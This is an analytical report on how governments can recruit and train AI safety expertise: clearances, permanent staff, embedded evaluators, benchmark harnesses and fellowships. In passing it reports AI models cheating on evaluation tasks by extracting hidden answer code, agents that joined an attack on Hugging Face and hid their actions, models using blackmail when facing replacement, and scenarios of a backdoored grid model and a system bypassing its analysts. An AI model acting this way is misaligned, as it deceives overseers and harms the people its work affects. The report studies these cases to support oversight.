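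An agency can loosen the conflict-of-interest rules for an outside expert by appointing her as a "special government employee", provided it expects her to serve no more than 130 days in a year. The ban on outside pay for government work, which was an obstacle for the Tech Force, does not apply to her, so she can draw salaries from both the agency and her employer. But she must still stay out of any matter that would directly affect her own finances or her employer's.

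Most of these personal rules don't apply to contractors. The government can award a contract without full competition when the need is urgent, or place orders under a contract it set up earlier, as FEMA, the disaster agency, has long done. Setting up an advance contract takes several months or more, but each order then takes from a few weeks to about two months. Agencies used more flexible research agreements to develop Covid-19 vaccines, but the Department of Commerce, which houses the US testing centre CAISI (now called CAISSI), has no authority to sign them.

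### From the start of a crisis to the first day at work

In the Institute for Law & AI's power-grid scenario, regional operators use a specially built frontier model to detect intruders. The model stops flagging a type of probe it used to catch, and power flows begin to fluctuate. The operators suspect that a foreign state has planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret signal can switch on. The federal government forms a task force, which might want an engineer from a frontier developer who specialises in finding backdoors.

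An agency that needs an AI security specialist with clearance first has to find one. The government has no complete list of these specialists, agencies often can't see what skills other agencies have, and many hiring managers don't know enough about AI to judge candidates quickly. Several agencies may also compete for the same few people.

The agency then chooses a legal route. It can't borrow the engineer under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act because she works for a company. If it hires her as a consultant, reviewers have to check that her work doesn't overlap with the duties of regular staff. It might be able to appoint her in days or a couple of weeks under the critical-need permission, but the expedited routes have usually taken three to six months.

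Meanwhile, ethics lawyers examine her shares and her ties to her employer. If her employer trained the grid's model, she may need a waiver to work on the case. The employer also has to release her, at a time when it may be urgently checking its own models for the same flaw.

Security clearance is likely to take the longest. A Secret clearance takes several months. To see intelligence about the foreign state, she would probably need Top Secret clearance with access to specially protected information. That takes at least six months, and often a year or more, because investigators interview relatives, neighbours and colleagues. A provisional clearance can save several months, but some agencies restrict it too heavily for it to be much use. How much past drug use counts against her may depend on the agency. Even if she already has clearance from another agency, transferring it can take weeks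 or months.

Finally, she needs a building pass, a laptop and access to files, which normally take a few weeks to arrange. Some of these steps can run in parallel, but if the task force first called her on the day the crisis began and she needed a full Top Secret clearance, she would still start work more than six months later.

The institute's main proposal is for an agency to hire experts and give them security clearances in advance, leave them in their ordinary jobs on "zero-hour" status, and call them in when an incident occurs. The most ambitious version is a national AI reserve corps, whose members would train together regularly and have pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists.

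Preparation would remove most of the wait for clearance, but it can't resolve every conflict of interest, because nobody knows in advance whose model will fail. A reserve drawn from several developers would let the government call on people whose employer was not involved, though they might still gain from a rival's failure. The institute's timings come largely from interviews and guides to ordinary hiring, so officials might move faster in a real emergency, but they would still need someone to approve exceptions during the crisis.

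### The case for permanent staff

A reserve of outside experts can't help until someone notices a crisis. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, August 2026) argues that AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress quickly and with little warning. Much of the information that would reveal this stays inside the companies. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had asked the government to help build the means to "pace" such research, but the paper argues that the United States lacks the institutions to do so.

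Writing for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, they recommend that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year. The think tank had earlier proposed that sum together with a staff of 184, about nine times the 20 or so people the centre had when the surge study came out. They say managing a response to automated research would probably take substantially more. They care even more about the centre's autonomy. They want it to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official, to advise agencies across the government, and to place its own staff inside the companies.

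The two proposals differ less in cost than they appear to. A budget of $84 million for 184 people comes to about $457,000 per person, which would also have to cover computing and all other expenses. The government could not match the companies' top salaries on that budget, so it would have to find enough capable people who would accept less, as many of AISI's staff have done.

Permanent employees wait for clearance only once, and they remember earlier tests. In another of the surge study's scenarios, a Pentagon threat-monitoring system begins to raise false alarms and bypass the analysts who should check them, which it never did in testing. Someone who had run those tests would know what they left out without having to work it out from the files, as a newcomer would.

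Permanent staff also have less reason to protect a company, because they don't have a job there to return to. The Institute for Law & AI accepts that experts who expect to return to their employers after a crisis may be more inclined to favour those employers. A permanent official may hope to work for a company one day, but the company isn't paying her while she examines its model.

Federal contracting rules also require agencies to keep some expertise on staff. Contractors may advise, but they may not make decisions that belong to the government, and the agency must have employees who can evaluate their work and come up with alternatives.

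But permanent posts provide continuity only if people stay in them. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for its AI Corps in 2024, and a number have since resigned or accepted the Trump administration's offer of deferred resignation. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* says federal hiring rules make it difficult for the Department of Commerce to recruit and keep top technical staff, and proposes a national AI laboratory. One person interviewed for the surge study thought understaffing was less acute at the existing national laboratories, which is slight evidence that the proposal could work.

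Fist and Khan's group also wants CAISI to organise a group of outside evaluators, and wants intelligence agencies to hire private AI specialists on contract. Both proposals therefore combine permanent staff with outside experts. If money is short, though, the permanent team should probably come first. A reserve would be hard to use without people inside government who can recognise a crisis, choose the right experts and check their work. A permanent team alone would be overstretched in an emergency, but it could at least start work.

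### Evaluators who work inside the companies

A government can also leave much of the testing to outside bodies. According to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, the American institute agreed in February 2025 to develop tests jointly with the company. Scale AI would run them for developers, who could choose whether to share the results with governments. The company argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing operations, which would be slow and expensive. That may be right, but Scale AI had a commercial interest in making the argument because it sells testing.

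Since September 2026 two leading developers have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the advance of AI models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the first step of his plan was to bring in embedded evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to it. OpenAI promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Both companies also joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing a White House agreement on independent evaluations.

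Anthropic announced its first placement on 15 October. Six METR employees now have office space, company laptops and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover.

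METR is the only organisation with this much access. Anthropic's system has two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest one need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, is at an early stage of working with Anthropic, and Hugging Face is in talks.

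OpenAI appears to have done less so far. On 22 October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR had published a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, before either company made its promise. Since the placement began, METR has reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but it had reviewed earlier reports from outside the company. So it is too early to tell whether working inside a company lets evaluators find things they would otherwise miss.

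The six evaluators remain METR's employees. Anthropic says evaluators must be experts, have access that extends to training and safeguards, be free to publish, and neither own shares in the company nor depend on it financially. It compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners answer to a public regulator, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which Reuters says worries some experts. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. If the government placed CAISI staff in the companies, as Fist and Khan's group recommends, the arrangement would be much closer to bank supervision.

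### Whether this eases the shortage

Embedded evaluators could help governments by publishing findings that officials can read without hiring anyone. The evaluators also gain experience close to that of a developer's own safety staff without joining the company, and some may later work for a government.

The number of evaluators is very small for now. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Krell works in an industry that sells security services, but the staffing numbers support his point. If all six companies that signed the White House agreement took in six evaluators each, they would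 need 36, more than CAISI's staff in late 2025.

Confidentiality makes the problem worse. The team is kept separate from the rest of METR, and Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. If other developers insist on the same terms, each will need its own closed team, and much of what an evaluator learns will be of no use to colleagues or to a government.

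The placements may also take people whom governments want. METR and Redwood Research are among the few organisations from which an American agency can borrow safety researchers under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. If those researchers are already working inside developers, fewer will be free to join an agency, and after a serious incident at a developer, both the developer and the government would need them at once. METR can also afford to compete for staff. In August it said it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That is not far short of the annual budget that Fist and Khan's group wants for CAISI, although the commitments may cover several years.

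Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people have left government for these organisations, so a drain of staff is a plausible risk but not an established one. The risk would be smaller if the evaluators trained newcomers instead of hiring experienced testers. Placing CAISI's own staff inside the companies would give the government direct access to what those staff learned, but it would have to recruit them from the same small group of people.

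## What can be learned only inside a frontier developer

Frontier experience covers several kinds of knowledge, some much easier for outsiders to learn than others. The kinds a government needs determine how much it gains by recruiting from developers instead of relying on early access to models or on evaluators who work on site.

The table separates five kinds. "Internal deployment" means a company's use of its own models, which often starts long before it releases them. The last column is the least certain, because nobody appears to have compared former developer staff with outsiders doing the same work.

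| Knowledge of | What developers publish | What outsiders can learn with access | What probably takes experience on the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | General descriptions, with little on methods or computing power | How a model's behaviour changed during training | Planning a large run and fixing it when it goes wrong |
| Elicitation | Recommended settings and some guides | How an unreleased model performs with the developer's own tools | Fairly little, though experience saves time |
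| Production safeguards | Summaries of protections and test results | Where a safeguard fails | Building a safeguard that does not spoil the product |
| Internal deployment | Risk reports and accounts of some incidents | What the company's AI agents did and whether monitoring caught it | Knowing which rules staff follow in practice |
| Release decisions | Safety frameworks and a report on each model | The evidence the company had, and what staff say about it | Weighing that evidence under commercial pressure |

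### What employers told MATS Research

In the last three months of 2025, MATS Research, which runs an AI safety research fellowship, held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees came from AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety organisations, think tanks, funding bodies and government.

In the interviews, the strongest evidence that some skills can be learned only inside a frontier developer concerns production safeguards, the protections a company builds into the models it sells. At these companies, some staff research new safety methods and others build them into products. The second group has to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. MATS Research says this work "cannot be studied outside frontier labs" and requires senior engineering skills that people usually develop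 over years in industry. Companies rely heavily on their own engineers to fill these posts because those engineers already know the systems.

This finding is about building safeguards. A tester can show that a safeguard fails without knowing how to build a better one, and AISI's red team regularly finds such failures. A government would need builders' knowledge when a company told it that a stronger safeguard would ruin the product, or when it wanted to write a rule requiring one. Some interviewees thought fellowships could teach part of the skill by letting fellows work together on large codebases. That would help fellows learn to navigate a large system, but it wouldn't give them practice making it safer while still satisfying customers.

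The interviews also suggest that people can learn to test models without working at a frontier developer. Developers will consider outside candidates for safety research posts if they have specific expertise, and MATS Research gives evaluating language models as an example.

MATS Research found that much of the knowledge of how government works is tacit too. Many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy, and they can't learn this from reading alone. An engineer who moves from a developer to a ministry therefore brings tacit knowledge of AI development, but the ministry has to teach her how government works, much as a developer would have to teach a civil servant how to build safeguards.

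These findings are informed opinion. John Teichman alone conducted and analysed the interviews and wrote the report. MATS Research chose the organisations based on its own understanding of the field, and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Fewer interviews dealt with governance, so the finding about government rests on a smaller sample. The managers had no way to test what outsiders could learn, and people who run a company's engineering teams may overrate how special the work is.

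### How test software changed a score from 62.7 to 99.9 percent

The evidence is better for elicitation, because testers have run the same model with and without its developer's know-how. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. The model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Testers need a harness, which is software that shows the model the game's state and carries out its moves.

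In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses. The Standard harness treats every developer's models alike, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter. The higher score also cost less to produce, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

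The harness affected the model's score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model scored 96.7 percent in OpenAI's harness with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum effort.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before the Astra test, had already explained why this happens. Two OpenAI employees were surprised by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and read through its attempts. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew past 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier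 reasoning still available, and runs them that way in its products. When the two employees turned on settings that addressed both problems, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

The low score looked like a weakness in the model, but much of the problem lay in the harness, and it took people who knew how OpenAI trains and runs its models to see that. A competent outside team may lack this know-how, and could mistake a harness problem for a weakness in the model when testing whether it can plan a cyber attack.

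But the know-how consisted of two settings that any customer can turn on. Once OpenAI explained them, outside testers could use them without having worked at the company. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores for each model and documents both methods in its open-source testing repository. Evaluators can share their own skills this way too. METR (2026) has released Hawk, its software for running evaluations at very large scale, for others to use, including at least one government unit.

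A tool still leaves testers dependent on the developer in two ways. ARC Prize can see that the adapter improves the score but cannot read the reasoning it carries forward. Testers also get the tool only if the developer shares it. OpenAI had an obvious reason to explain why its model had scored too low on a famous benchmark. It would have much less reason to tell a government that testers had underestimated how well a model could help an attacker. Former employees might notice such an omission, which is one of the better reasons to have a few of them on a testing team.

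Someone also has to understand what each score means. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with its developer's features switched on. After the launch, a comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent spread widely, although the figures came from different harnesses. TNW admits that it published the comparison. An official could avoid that mistake without having worked at OpenAI, but she would need to know enough to ask how a score was produced.

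### METR's three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, with much more help than an ordinary customer gets. OpenAI provided the final model and a "railfree" version with its guardrails removed. It also gave METR the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software, and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on them more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

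The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored the cheating. METR (2026) normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave about 11.3 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but removed all the data for several long tasks, so the true figure could lie anywhere between 13 and 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

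The three figures differ because the testers had to decide what to measure. A model that finds hidden source code has not solved the task, but it has shown a skill that matters to anyone worried about hacking. Experience at OpenAI would not obviously have helped with that decision, since an insider would have had to make it too. METR made it openly by publishing all three figures.

METR also relied partly on OpenAI's evidence to answer the most important question, which was whether the model could fully automate AI research. METR's own measurement could not settle this. It concluded that the model could not do so, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

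The test also could not show whether OpenAI's models were learning to hide bad behaviour from the company's monitoring. METR says a traditional pre-release test cannot answer this question, because answering it requires deep access to internal systems. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

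### Three outsiders investigate an incident

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was running them through a cyber test. OpenAI then allowed three outsiders to investigate how the agents had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, who was on a contract with METR.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

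People who did not work for the company used this material to reconstruct how the agents cooperated, why they joined the attack and how they tried to conceal their actions. This detailed account of internal deployment is the best evidence so far that access can replace experience for this kind of work.

They needed broad access to do it. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out in a draft that this set had gaps, and OpenAI provided a much larger one for the third visit. They learned only then that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of an agent. An OpenAI engineer might have realised this sooner, although the company was still revising its own understanding of the incident.

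The three also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which contained errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. Company staff would have had as much to read but would not have had to finish in six days.

Much of what the investigators did not examine was outside their agreement with OpenAI. The agreement set seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request, and excluded how the behaviour arose during training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and repair plans were adequate. The investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They could request data from OpenAI's systems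 but could not search those systems themselves. Their work therefore doesn't show whether outsiders could have answered the questions about training and safeguards.

OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public. Wijk and colleagues say the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in also influenced some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. A former employee working for a regulator with legal powers would not need an invitation and could be blunter.

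All three investigators came from non-profits, but any of them may have worked for a developer earlier, so the investigation doesn't prove that people without company experience would do as well. They were also experienced specialists, and a government would find it hard to recruit many people like them.

### What evaluators learn by working on site

The investigation followed an incident, but *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, argues that evaluators need similar access all the time. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour. Outside testers have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release, when the developer may already have been using it internally for months. The danger can also depend on whether the developer monitors all its uses of the model and how it responds to warnings, which testers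 cannot learn from the model alone. Apollo Research has an interest in the argument because it hopes to do this kind of work, but the Hugging Face attack did involve a model that OpenAI had not released.

Some outside assessors have had access to models still in development. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the candidates for final release.

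In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can get access to models saved at different stages of training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. This lets outsiders study training runs, the part of their work that developers publish least about. Outsiders can learn from the records how a model's behaviour changed, but they won't have to decide whether to stop an expensive run because something looks wrong.

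Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Among other things, they will check whether training rewarded a model for secretly working against its developer, and whether OpenAI would notice if it did. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

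The main restriction is on talking to staff, which matters because people pass on tacit knowledge largely in conversation. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She also said no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

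Even when OpenAI employees do talk, Apollo Research can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators establish it independently. An evaluator may therefore learn a good deal about how the company works that a government will never read.

Anthropic's terms for METR are more generous on this point. Clubic reports that the company encourages its employees to share information with the six METR evaluators as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. It generally withholds its models' architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

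These terms did not apply to one of METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the review is evidence only of what experts can do with a document, and the reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight.

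Frontier developers seem to think outsiders can learn a lot in a few months on site. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. In October they were discussing whether to have employees watch evaluators at work and whether to bar evaluators from working at two developers at once. Their worry is mostly about secrets, though, which an evaluator could pick up in an afternoon without learning how to run a training team.

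Evaluators' access has revealed least about how companies make release decisions. An evaluator can read the evidence, compare it with the company's safety framework and ask staff who argued for delay. But the legally privileged material that Anthropic withholds may include advice that influenced the decision. Apollo Research is also concerned that evaluators' findings may have little influence on companies' decisions about their models. An evaluator who has no part in a decision also learns less about how people make it. A former manager who has sat through several disputed launches probably knows things about them that no documents would show, and a government could learn some of this by interviewing her without hiring her.

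### How quickly the knowledge goes out of date

Very little direct evidence shows how long frontier experience stays useful. Some teams at frontier companies told MATS Research that their ways of working had "completely changed" in three years, mainly because AI now does more of the work. By late 2026, Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving had been away from their old companies for about three years.

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek said in April 2026 that its new V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models. If that is accurate, whatever gives the leading companies their performance advantage loses some of its value within six months. But this is DeepSeek's own estimate, and a rival can match a model's results without knowing how its developer achieved them.

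A former employee's knowledge of unreleased models probably goes out of date first, while her knowledge of the company's tools and working methods might last a year or two. Her judgement should last longer. Managers told MATS Research that senior engineers use AI coding tools much better than juniors do, because they recognise badly designed code and correct it. Having seen a safety test go wrong, or a company talk itself into a launch, probably stays useful in the same way, even as the models change.

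Access can replace most inside experience for testing models and investigating what they did, provided that it includes unreleased models, the developer's own test settings, raw records and conversations with staff. Access is a poor substitute for having built a safeguard or run a large training project, and nobody has shown that it teaches outsiders how companies decide on a release. A government therefore has good reason to hire a few people who have done those jobs, but it should secure access first. Skilled testers can start work once they have access, even if no former insiders have been hired, and any former insiders would be relying largely on memory within a year or two without it.

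## Whether research fellowships train people who can do the work

A government that doesn't hire its testers from AI companies needs someone to train them. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, research fellowships have become the default way for researchers to enter the field. Charities and AI companies fund the fellowships, and governments mostly hope to hire the graduates.

### From an introductory course to a first job

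Newcomers often start with an introductory course. The non-profit BlueDot Impact runs the best-known ones. Participants study online for a few hours a week and discuss the reading in small groups. The courses don't teach them to run a test, but selective programmes expect them to know the material. For its winter 2023–24 fellowship, MATS told applicants that its ideal candidate knew as much about AI safety as someone who had finished BlueDot's alignment course.

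ARENA is a technical bootcamp that teaches the engineering skills safety research requires. It runs for about five weeks in London and covers participants' costs, according to *Programs Directory*, a personal website that lists such schemes. Its curriculum is public, so a government could teach the same material to its own staff.

The next step is a mentored fellowship. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, its winter 2027 programme lasts 12 weeks, full time, in Berkeley or London. Fellows receive $1,600 a week plus housing and travel, and those on technical projects can spend up to $16,000 a month on computing. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also see a research manager, who helps them plan the project and get past obstacles. They write a research plan halfway through and present their results at the end.

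Fellows with a strong project and their mentor's endorsement can apply for an extension of 6 or 12 months, and about 80 percent of those who apply get one. They then look for a job, although many people skip some of these stages. For *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Chris Clay studied the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who had taken part in one of nine advanced fellowships. Only 12.4 percent listed an earlier fellowship, though he notes that people are less likely to list junior ones.

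MATS Research thanks Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy for funding. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that Coefficient Giving supplies well over half of all charitable money for AI safety. A change in that foundation's strategy could therefore shrink the supply of people governments hope to hire.

The developers also run their own fellowships. Anthropic's lasts four months and pays $3,850 a week, with about $15,000 a month for computing, according to Almeida (2026) on Granted AI's blog. The weekly pay is equivalent to about $200,000 a year, more than a US agency is allowed to pay an outside consultant. Anthropic's fellows do work similar to an evaluator's. In one of their projects, Anthropic reports, models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict between goals.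 OpenAI's *Safety Fellowship*, a pilot for outside researchers, was due to start on 14 September 2026.

### Thousands of applicants and some empty places

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the review of hiring material from spring 2026, reports that many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Its author expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish such programmes in 2026, and says many programmes take fewer people than they have room for. The acceptance rates come from her own research, which she said was coming soon but which doesn't seem to have appeared since. She gives no source for the number of graduates. For governance and policy, she counts 15 to 20 fellowships and guesses that they produce several hundred graduates a year.

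Individual programmes' published figures make the low acceptance rates believable. Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship in London, says it typically accepts around 3 percent of applicants. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 received offers, or 5.7 percent. In winter 2023–24, MATS accepted 15 percent of 429 applicants. It doubled its intake in that time, but the number of applicants grew fivefold.

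These rates make the field look harder to enter than it is, because the same people apply to several programmes. Somebody who applies to eight and is accepted by only one adds seven rejections to the statistics. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) recommends polishing the general application, because most fellowships ask similar questions and the answers can largely be reused. The applicant who wrote it spent 22 hours applying to MATS without getting an offer.

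The estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 graduates is also uncertain. The most detailed count of the whole field, from September 2025, found about 1,100 full-time equivalents. If four in five of the 2026 graduates stayed, the field would more than double in a year. It may be growing that fast, but the estimate probably includes short or part-time programmes and may count people twice if they complete two fellowships in a year.

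Programmes with many applicants still have empty places, probably because they would rather leave a place empty than give it to someone who might waste a mentor's time. In 2024 MATS said it would rather risk rejecting a strong participant than risk admitting a weak one. One of its cohorts had room for 80 fellows and took 77, which MATS said was partly because some mentors accepted fewer fellows than it had offered them.

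Such caution would make more sense if programmes could reliably tell strong applicants from weak ones. MATS now uses a reasoning test, written answers and, for experimental research, a three-to-five-hour coding assessment. Mentors then interview and rank the candidates. In an unsigned analysis, apparently an internal review, MATS (2026) compared earlier applications with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. Information from the applications explained 8 to 34 percent of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. A commercial coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated their work.

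That finding arises partly because only accepted fellows were rated. MATS had already used the test to help choose them, so their scores were probably too similar to explain much. Programmes still probably turn away many people who would have done as well as those they accept. A government that recruits only graduates of the best-known fellowships will miss these people too.

### What fellows learn in three months

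The evidence on skills comes mostly from mentors and fellows, who both have reasons to think well of their programme. In winter 2023–24, mentors assessed 56 MATS fellows and judged that 41 percent could get a job offer from a developer's safety team and 77 percent could be the first author of a paper at a leading conference. These were predictions by mentors who had chosen and supervised the fellows they were rating. Fellows rated their own technical depth about 1.5 points higher on a ten-point scale by the end of the programme.

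In an alumni survey in the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked how the programme had helped. Alumni mentioned better research or technical skills most often, 32 times. They also mentioned a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times, so credentials and contacts together came up more often than skills. A good reference helps a graduate get a testing job but doesn't improve her ability to do the testing.

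Managers told MATS Research that the best evidence about a candidate is having worked with her, or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. They considered ordinary academic references nearly worthless because professors call all their students brilliant. A fellowship therefore works partly as a long job interview. Several employers wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of fellows' independence, speed and research judgement.

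Some employers thought three months was too short. A fellow may do excellent work because her mentor chose a good question and corrected her mistakes every week, so an employer can't easily tell whether she could manage alone. The extension helps employers judge this. Other employers suggested four-week trials instead, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

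The subject of a fellow's project also matters to a government that wants evaluators. In winter 2023–24, just over half of the MATS presentations were about interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. This research is valuable but gives little practice in evaluation and elicitation. MATS planned at the time to reduce interpretability's share, but a government should still look at what each fellow worked on, because two graduates of the same programme may have learned very different skills.

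### Where the alumni go

When MATS advertised its summer 2026 programme, it said that 80 percent of alumni who had finished before 2025 now worked on AI safety. In another announcement, MATS said that around 10 percent had co-founded AI safety start-ups, including Apollo Research, which now has evaluators working at OpenAI. By August 2026 MATS had 631 alumni and reported that 75 percent of those who had finished before 2026 worked on AI safety. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that people are leaving the field, since it includes the 2025 fellows, some of whom may still have been looking for work.

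MATS doesn't appear to have published a response rate for these figures, or the shares of alumni who went to companies, governments and non-profits. The figures may come from its 2025 alumni survey, which had 123 respondents. MATS counted 446 fellows a few months later, so if it surveyed nearly all of them, just over a quarter responded. According to the analysis of that survey, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, so the results are an upper bound.

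"Working on AI safety" also covers more than employment. MATS followed up the 36 fellows in its spring 2024 extension and found that 61 percent were working full time on AI safety by that December. But 33 percent were doing independent research, 22 percent were pursuing a PhD, and only 6 percent had posts at technical safety organisations. A further 17 percent had not found work. The group was small, and the follow-up came soon after the programme, so many may have found permanent posts later.

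Clay's comparison of nine fellowships also found about 80 percent of alumni still in the field, most of them in non-profits. He calls this figure a rough indication because he produced it quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of what counted as AI safety work. He estimates that his profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni. For MATS, he found 218 people, fewer than half of those it had trained.

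The agreement between Clay and MATS is weaker support than it looks. People who have left the field are less likely to answer a survey from their old fellowship, and may also have dropped it from their LinkedIn profiles, so both methods would overstate how many people stay. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says the true share who stay across all advanced fellowships is probably not much above 80 percent and could be lower, especially for short or remote programmes.

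Clay found that 11.1 percent of fellows went on to another fellowship, and at ERA, one of the nine programmes, the share was 20.2 percent. A second fellowship can be a sensible way to change subject, much as students take several internships. But some of these fellows may be waiting for a job that doesn't exist yet, and retention figures alone don't show which fellows are in which group.

### What they would have done otherwise

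A high share of alumni working in AI safety is weak evidence that a fellowship made a difference, because fellowships choose people who already want to work in the field. A programme that taught nothing could have 80 percent of its alumni working in AI safety if it selected well enough.

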